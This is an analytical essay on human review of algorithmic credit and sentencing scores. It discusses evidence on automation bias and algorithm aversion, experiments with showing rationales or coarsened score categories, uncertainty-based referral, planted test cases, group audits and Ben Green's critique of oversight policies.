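Suppose a lending system recommends 100 wrong credit limits, 50 of them off by €1,000 and 50 off by €10,000. A loan officer changes 20 of the limits with small errors but only five of those with large errors. She has changed a quarter of the limits but missed 45 of the 50 large errors.

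Deference could explain this pattern, but so could the difficulty of the cases. A model may make its largest errors in unusual cases, such as a business with irregular seasonal income, and people may find the same cases hard. If officers also misjudged these businesses without a recommendation, the main problem would be their lack of knowledge.

Professionals sometimes intervene in the right cases. Lee and colleagues describe research by De-Arteaga and others on workers who screened calls to a child welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of risk, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

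Lee and colleagues tested directly whether experts follow whatever score they see. They studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university, whose admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models with similar accuracy and chose at random which model's score to show. The models gave different scores to more than 70 percent of applicants. Showing officers the higher score didn't meaningfully increase an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

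Those officers clearly weren't copying the score. But the university had introduced it as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no recommendation to admit or refuse. The experiment also didn't include scores that plainly conflicted with the file. A bank analyst who sees a recommended decision may behave differently.

### Whether judges rely too much on scores

Legal writers often worry that judges and officials will defer to automated advice, and the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts "does not suggest over-reliance". They note that judges often override the advice, that showing the score in the Dane County trial didn't significantly change the judge's error rate, and that Virginia's instrument appears to have influenced judges less over time.

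Judges in Kentucky also often departed from a risk assessment's recommendations. Green and Chen report that the state began requiring judges in 2011 to consider the assessment in every pretrial release decision. It recommended immediate release without money bail for 90 percent of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35 percent, before falling back toward its earlier level.

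This evidence is good reason to reject the idea that judges routinely do what a score recommends, but it is weaker evidence that they notice the score's mistakes. Suppose a judge overrides 300 of 1,000 recommendations because she thinks drug offenders deserve more leniency than the instrument allows. Twenty of the 1,000 worksheets include a conviction that belongs to someone else, and she notices two of these mistakes, though the court record in the file would reveal each one. Her 30 percent override rate makes her look independent, but she has followed 18 of the 20 scores she had the clearest reason to reject.

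The fall in the recommendation's average influence in Virginia doesn't settle the question either. Judges there may have learned to use it more carefully, ignoring it when they had a strong view of the case but still following it when they were undecided. Or they may have become less interested in the worksheets.

The randomized trial in Dane County is the strongest support for Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion. But the error rate could have stayed the same because the score improved some decisions while automation bias worsened others. The students in the flight simulator missed many events because of their aid and still performed better overall. In Dane County, however, showing the score raised agreement with it by only about six percentage points. Unless many changes in opposite directions canceled out, the score probably changed few decisions, which limits the harm automation bias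 could have done there.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that good studies cover only a few instruments and that they didn't search the literature systematically. Their conclusion also concerns scores that judges often had reasons to distrust. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. If trust works this way in courts, judges might check a more reliable AI system less carefully and be more likely to miss its rare mistakes.

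### Telling the explanations apart

Judges and loan officers can misuse a score for several reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

| Explanation | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | When the file contradicts the output, people who see the output make more errors than people who have only the file. |
| Algorithm aversion | People reject advice more often when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think the same advice comes from a person, and their results get worse. |
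| Selective use | Overrides cluster around particular facts or groups, even among cases with the same score and recommendation. |
| Fear of blame | People decide differently when others will see the recommendation than when only they will, although the advice is the same. |
| Lack of time | Similar cases get worse decisions on busy days, and the errors fall when people have more time. |

A high override rate doesn't by itself show algorithm aversion. Lee and colleagues describe early experiments in which people rejected an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperformed human forecasts. In other experiments, members of the public gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. A judge who rejects a score because she has better information isn't showing aversion, and neither were the Pennsylvania judges who didn't know that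 their instrument existed.

Evidence that people use recommendations selectively doesn't show whether they do so for legitimate or discriminatory reasons. Selective use can be legitimate, as with Virginia judges' leniency toward young offenders. It would be discriminatory if those judges were more willing to follow a lenient recommendation when the offender was white.

Fear of blame can look like either deference or aversion. A judge may follow a recommendation to release someone because the recommendation would protect her from blame if he reoffends, then reject the next such recommendation because the defendant is notorious and nobody would accept the score as an excuse. Researchers could separate this fear from her beliefs about risk by asking her to estimate each defendant's risk privately. If her estimate for a defendant stays at 10 percent but she becomes more willing to release him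 when the recommendation goes on the public record, the recommendation is affecting her decision by protecting her from blame.

Lack of time overlaps with automation bias, because heavy workloads make people monitor systems less. An analyst with three minutes per file may know she should read the bank statements but not have time. If she has 15 minutes and still doesn't open them when the model approves, lack of time isn't the main reason. The bank could record her decisions and which documents she opens, although opening a document doesn't prove that she considered it.

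More than one explanation can apply to the same people. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly ignored a discriminatory system's advice, which might suggest algorithm aversion, but the advice still shifted their choices toward men. Neither result shows automation bias, because the participants had no separate evidence that contradicted the advice.

A direct test of automation bias in judges would be fairly simple. Because inserting false scores into real cases would be unethical, researchers could give some judges old files in which a worksheet contradicts the criminal record, and give other judges the same files without the worksheet. If the judges with the worksheet more often treated the offender as having a conviction that wasn't on his record, the difference between the groups would measure the bias.

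## Which designs make human review more than a formality?

Human review is most useful when reviewers have information the model lacks and can see enough of how it produced a recommendation to tell where it went wrong. In a field experiment, loan evaluators overrode an algorithm more successfully when they could see the main factors behind its recommendations. In an online experiment, loan specialists made better decisions when shown a simple category instead of a full risk score, but mostly because they followed the model more closely. Much less evidence supports some other common proposals, such as requiring written reasons or planting test cases.

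### Showing the algorithm's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports an experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The people had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or didn't. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the gain varied across the four settings.

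The Arizona State University news article *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* describes the same experiment and interviews Tian Lu, one of the paper's authors. Its introduction attributes the better decisions to "encouraging" loan officers to evaluate the AI critically, but Lu explains that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's key factors.

The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. According to Lu, the gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Seeing the rationale helped them choose which recommendations to reject, though it didn't make them disagree much more often. Their overrides were much more likely to help when the recommendation seemed to conflict with the rationale, such as a recommendation to refuse a shopkeeper a loan that listed steady sales and prompt repayment among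 the main factors.

Wang and colleagues found that disagreement had a nonlinear effect, and Lu says that too much of it made decisions worse. Suppose 35 of the 50 recommendations that look most suspicious to an evaluator are wrong, but only 20 of the next 50 are. Overriding the first 50 produces a net gain of 20 correct decisions, but overriding the next 50 as well reduces that gain to 10.

Lu also describes the results as fairer, because evaluators wrongly rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more who would default. This helps borrowers, but it doesn't show that men and women, or different ethnic groups, benefited equally.

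Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators added nothing when they had only a lot of information or only the machine's explanations. With both, they made significantly better decisions and showed less gender bias. Having both may help because an explanation might show that the model counted a fall in income against an applicant, while the file shows that she was on parental leave. The two papers share two authors and much of their design, so they may not independently confirm each other.

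### Replacing a score with a category

Dreyfuss and Hoong (*Calibrated Coarsening*, 2025) tested whether showing people a less detailed score could improve their decisions. They recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice decisions, each specialist judged 50 simplified versions of real applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. The AI model was trained on data from about 300,000 applicants at the lender Home Credit and had an AUC of 0.79.

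| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's score, from 0 to 100 | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66 percent of the time. The full score gave no statistically significant improvement over the application alone, but the category with its boundary at 50 beat every other condition. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster with this category than with the full score. When later offered a choice, 69 of the 149 specialists still preferred the full score, 45 wanted a category and 35 wanted no AI.

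### Where to put the boundary

In the theory, the boundary is the cutoff a lender would use if it had only the model, set by the lending rule described earlier. The experiment paid the same for every correct decision, so both kinds of mistake were equally costly and the boundary was 50 percent. The lender in the earlier example, which stood to gain €600 or lose €6,000, would need a boundary at about a 91 percent chance of repayment. With a 50 percent boundary, it would recommend many loans on which it expected to lose money.

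Moving the boundary changes the recommendation for applicants between the old boundary and the new one. It also changes how often people follow the message, since "above 70" is stronger evidence than "above 50". Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the model's own cutoff is close to the best boundary if both a small shift changes few people's willingness to follow the message and the cases in which they follow it resemble the rest.

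They also prove that a perfectly rational reviewer would do best with the full score. A category can help real reviewers because they often weigh the score badly, and these specialists gave too much weight to their own impressions. Suppose a specialist counts her own estimate three times as heavily as the AI's. Her estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying is 45 percent, and the AI's is 60 percent. Her combined estimate is 48.75 percent, so she refuses the loan. If she instead learns only that the score is above 50, and knows that such scores average 80, she uses 80 in place of 60. Her combined estimate rises to 53.75 percent, and she approves the loan.

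The category can also do harm. If her own estimate is 38 percent and the AI's is 95 percent, she would approve the loan with the full score (52.25 percent) but refuse it with the category (48.5 percent). Whether the category helps overall depends on which situation is more common. In the experiment, it mainly led specialists to approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused.

However, the specialists had no information that the model lacked. The model alone would have been right 82 percent of the time, so they would have done best to copy it. The experiment shows how to reduce mistaken overrides, but not how to help people find a model's mistakes. An analyst who learns that an applicant has just lost his job needs to know whether the score was 52 or 95, which the category doesn't show. A bank could show her the category first and then let her open the score and its main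 factors, which Colorado's rules for reviewers would probably require.

The benefit may also depend on who is judging and on the task. The category improved men's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points compared with no AI, but women's by 2.6. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a 2025 study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which online participants checking facts did no better with coarser AI signals than with full ones.

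Courts already use risk categories. Virginia's checkbox fits the theory because a checked box always indicates a lower risk than a blank one, but Pennsylvania's label doesn't fit because it covers both the lowest and the highest risks.

### What shapes review inside a bank

Both experiments changed what appeared on a reviewer's screen. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) looked at the organization around the reviewer. They held a roundtable with 13 experts on German consumer lending and then interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. They didn't measure lending outcomes, so their findings show what may influence reviewers but not how much each factor matters.

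One factor is how far an analyst may depart from the model. The analysts who handled yellow-light cases could largely reassess the application themselves. Incentives also matter, because a bonus for the amount lent encourages more risk than a bonus for accurate forecasts. Employees who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may be less willing to override the model. Züger and colleagues also found that even some experts greatly overestimated what their fairly simple scoring systems could do.

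Some cases don't fit the model's form. An adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the system would treat him as having no income. Online forms often have no box where an applicant could explain this. Like the parents on leave, he would depend on an employee choosing to process the application manually.

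The same freedom can lead to bad refusals. Another interviewee said that credit departments sometimes reject a sound business because a different company in its industry once defaulted. Züger and colleagues recommend that banks appoint somebody to oversee the whole process and explain it to everyone involved. That person could also notice if analysts kept rejecting the same industry without evidence.

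### Judging before seeing the advice

If a reviewer records her view before seeing the model's answer, she can't anchor on that answer, and the bank can later check whether it changed her mind. In the coarsening experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong showed the AI's signal before the application in a random 10 percent of cases. The order did not systematically affect decisions, but only about 600 decisions had the AI's signal first, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

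Outside lending, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that "cognitive forcing", which includes making people answer before they see advice, can reduce over-reliance on AI. It takes extra time, and people may defend their first answer. This design is therefore better suited to reviewers who accept nearly all AI advice than to specialists who already trust themselves too much. A European bank that stores these first estimates should also expect applicants to ask for them, since an opinion about a person is generally personal data.

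### Sending uncertain cases to a person

The German yellow light reserves analysts' time for cases in which the model's prediction is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of this idea. In "selective abstention", the system hides an uncertain prediction and the person decides without it. In "selective friction", the person sees the prediction with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

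They measure uncertainty with entropy. If the model gives a probability p of default, its entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the predicted probability is 50 percent. If the system flags every prediction with an entropy of at least 0.9, it flags probabilities between about 32 and 68 percent.

A lender has to adapt this entropy measure to its own cutoff. With a cutoff of 9.1 percent risk of default, an applicant exactly at the cutoff has an entropy of only 0.44 and would get no flag. An applicant with a 50 percent risk would get one, although refusing that applicant is an easy decision. The lender should instead flag applicants whose true risk could plausibly lie on either side of 9.1 percent.

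Referral also helps only if the person can add something. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025), the randomized car-loan experiment mentioned earlier, found that the algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit than human underwriters, with 6.8 percent fewer defaults. Its advantage came from the harder loans, which an uncertainty rule would send to people. In radiology, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that contextual information improved doctors' average performance but AI predictions didn't. A bank that refers an applicant to an analyst should therefore let the analyst request documents or call the applicant.

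Referring uncertain cases to human analysts can burden some groups more than others. A model often has less data on groups that lenders have served badly in the past, so its predictions about them are less certain. Suppose it refers 30 of every 100 recent immigrants and 10 of every 100 other applicants, and each referral takes a week. Even if analysts treat everyone equally, recent immigrants will be three times as likely to wait that extra week.

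Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues argue that both designs carry this risk, but that a flag is easier to justify because the reviewer still sees the prediction. They are unsure whether flags improve decisions in practice.

### Reasons for overriding and for agreeing

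If a reviewer must explain each override, she has to identify a fact that justifies it, and the lender can learn from her explanations. But if only overrides need an explanation, agreeing takes less work, which gives a tired reviewer a reason to agree. Requiring reasons for both removes this imbalance, though reviewers may write only stock phrases.

The evidence is indirect, because none of the lending or court studies described so far tested a requirement to give reasons for agreeing. The child welfare workers described earlier rejected wrong scores more often than right ones even though each override needed a supervisor's approval, so a modest hurdle doesn't always prevent good overrides. In flight simulators, making pilots accountable had no significant effect.

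An analyst who reviews 200 files a week would need ten hours to write reasons for all of them, at three minutes each. A bank could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen after she has decided. This would take her one hour, and she would have to be ready to explain every decision because she couldn't predict which cases the bank would choose. An American lender must also make sure that these reasons match the ones in its adverse action notice.

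### Limiting caseloads

A reviewer with enough time can read the evidence and ask questions. In lending, the best evidence that time matters comes from Chen and colleagues, who found weaker performance during the Chinese lender's busiest hours, though more difficult borrowers may also apply then.

An analyst who works on files for seven hours a day can review 84 of them at five minutes each, but only 21 at 20 minutes each. If a bank quadruples the time per file without hiring anyone, applicants will wait longer or the bank will have to automate more refusals. Automating more refusals could make Article 22 of the GDPR apply again. More time also doesn't guarantee that analysts will pay closer attention, so the bank would need to check whether the extra 15 minutes led them to find more mistakes.

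### Planting test cases

A bank could add invented files with known errors to an analyst's queue and count how many she catches. This would measure whether she overrides the right outputs, which an override rate can't do. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Test cases also give reviewers a reason to stay alert. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a formal model to show that people have less reason to make an effort as an AI system improves, so a better system can produce worse results when combined with a person. If each check takes ten minutes, a careful reviewer finds an error about every 100 minutes when the system is wrong once in ten cases, but only about every 33 hours when it is wrong once in 200. Adding 50 test cases with invented errors to 1,000 real files would raise the error rate from one in 200 to about one in 19.

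This would add 5 percent to her workload and give only a rough measure of her skill. If she caught 30 of the 50, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 74 percent. The bank would also have to count how often she rejected correct outputs. Otherwise, an analyst who rejected every output would get a perfect score.

The lending and court studies described earlier don't show whether regular test cases would improve real decisions. Staff may learn to recognize invented files, and may resent the testing if managers use it to discipline them. In Germany, an employee works council can usually insist on a say in software that monitors performance. The bank must also keep invented debts out of real customers' records.

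### Comparing outcomes between groups

An audit by group can reveal patterns that nobody can see in a single file. The auditor should compare people with similar scores and count overrides in each direction, since reviewers may be lenient toward one group and harsh toward another. If the system refers uncertain cases, the auditor should also record who gets referred and how long they wait.

The studies of judges in Kentucky and Virginia show that such comparisons can reveal unequal treatment, but not that telling judges or loan officers about it changes their behavior. The comparisons are also unreliable when they cover few cases. If an analyst rejects two of ten favorable recommendations for women and one of ten for men, the difference could easily be chance.

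Auditors also need data that lenders often don't have. Regulation B generally prevents American lenders from asking about race, except for home loans and voluntary self-tests, and the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. A lender can estimate ethnicity from names and addresses, but errors in those estimates can hide a real gap or create a false one. If an audit finds a gap, the lender generally can't set a different cutoff for each race. It would have to change the model, the training or the rules for everyone.

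### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who ran the *Disparate Interactions* experiment with Yiling Chen, thinks that better review procedures may not be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supervise it, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

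In *Loomis*, the court allowed COMPAS scores partly because judges were free to reject them. That freedom is a weak justification for using the scores if judges can't tell when to reject one.

Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under this rule, Virginia would have needed evidence before 2002 that judges would use its worksheet to divert low-risk offenders. Green's proposal concerns government, but a financial regulator could ask banks for similar evidence.

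The best reply is that judges and officials who decide without an algorithm have never had to pass such a test. If they make worse decisions than an imperfect algorithm with imperfect oversight, requiring proof only for the algorithm keeps the worse system in place. Proof can also be hard to get before an algorithm is in use. Volunteers who read invented files may behave differently from judges with real defendants, and the Dane County trial was possible only because a working court used the score.

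Proving that a design improves decisions might also take more cases than many courts have. Suppose 20 percent of decisions turn out badly and a new design would cut this to 18 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 6,000 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The published Dane County analysis had 1,891 cases in total.

These are good objections to requiring complete proof in advance, but they don't justify adopting a system permanently on the assumption that people will supervise it well. An agency could begin with a limited randomized trial, combine its results with those of other courts, and stop using the algorithm on a fixed date unless the evidence supported keeping it. This would preserve most of what Green wants while letting agencies collect the evidence he asks for.

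### What a court could adopt

Judicial independence means that nobody outside the normal appeal process can tell a judge how to decide a case or punish her for the result. A court can therefore change what information judges get and how much time they have more easily than it can control when they override an algorithm's recommendation.

A court could put the risk score at the end of the pre-sentence report and state how often local offenders in each category reoffended. It could also flag scores for types of offender who rarely appear in the validation data. The defense should see everything the judge sees, as well as the full score if the judge gets only a category. A legislature or sentencing commission should openly choose the boundaries between categories, because that involves deciding which mistakes are worse, and should leave them advisory.

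Requiring judges to give reasons is compatible with their independence, because they already explain many sentences and appeal courts review them. The requirement should apply whether or not the judge follows the score. *Loomis* already comes close to this by making judges explain which factors besides the score support the sentence. Requiring a supervisor's permission to depart from a score, or setting a quota for overrides, would be much harder to defend.

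Test cases would have to stay out of live proceedings, but judges could practice on closed files in which a worksheet contradicts the criminal record, and receive their results privately. Courts could publish district-wide audits by group and give each judge only her own figures. In Virginia, where the legislature reappoints judges, publishing individual override rates could pressure a judge to follow scores she had good reasons to reject. Smaller caseloads would not interfere with anyone's judgment, but the legislature would have to pay for more judges.

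A judge could also write down a provisional sentence before opening the risk assessment. If the judge in *Loomis* had done this, he could have checked his claim that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. Defendants would want to see the note whenever the final sentence was longer than the provisional one, but courts normally keep a judge's preliminary thinking confidential. A court could avoid this conflict by trying the procedure first on closed cases, where the notes couldn't affect anyone's sentence.
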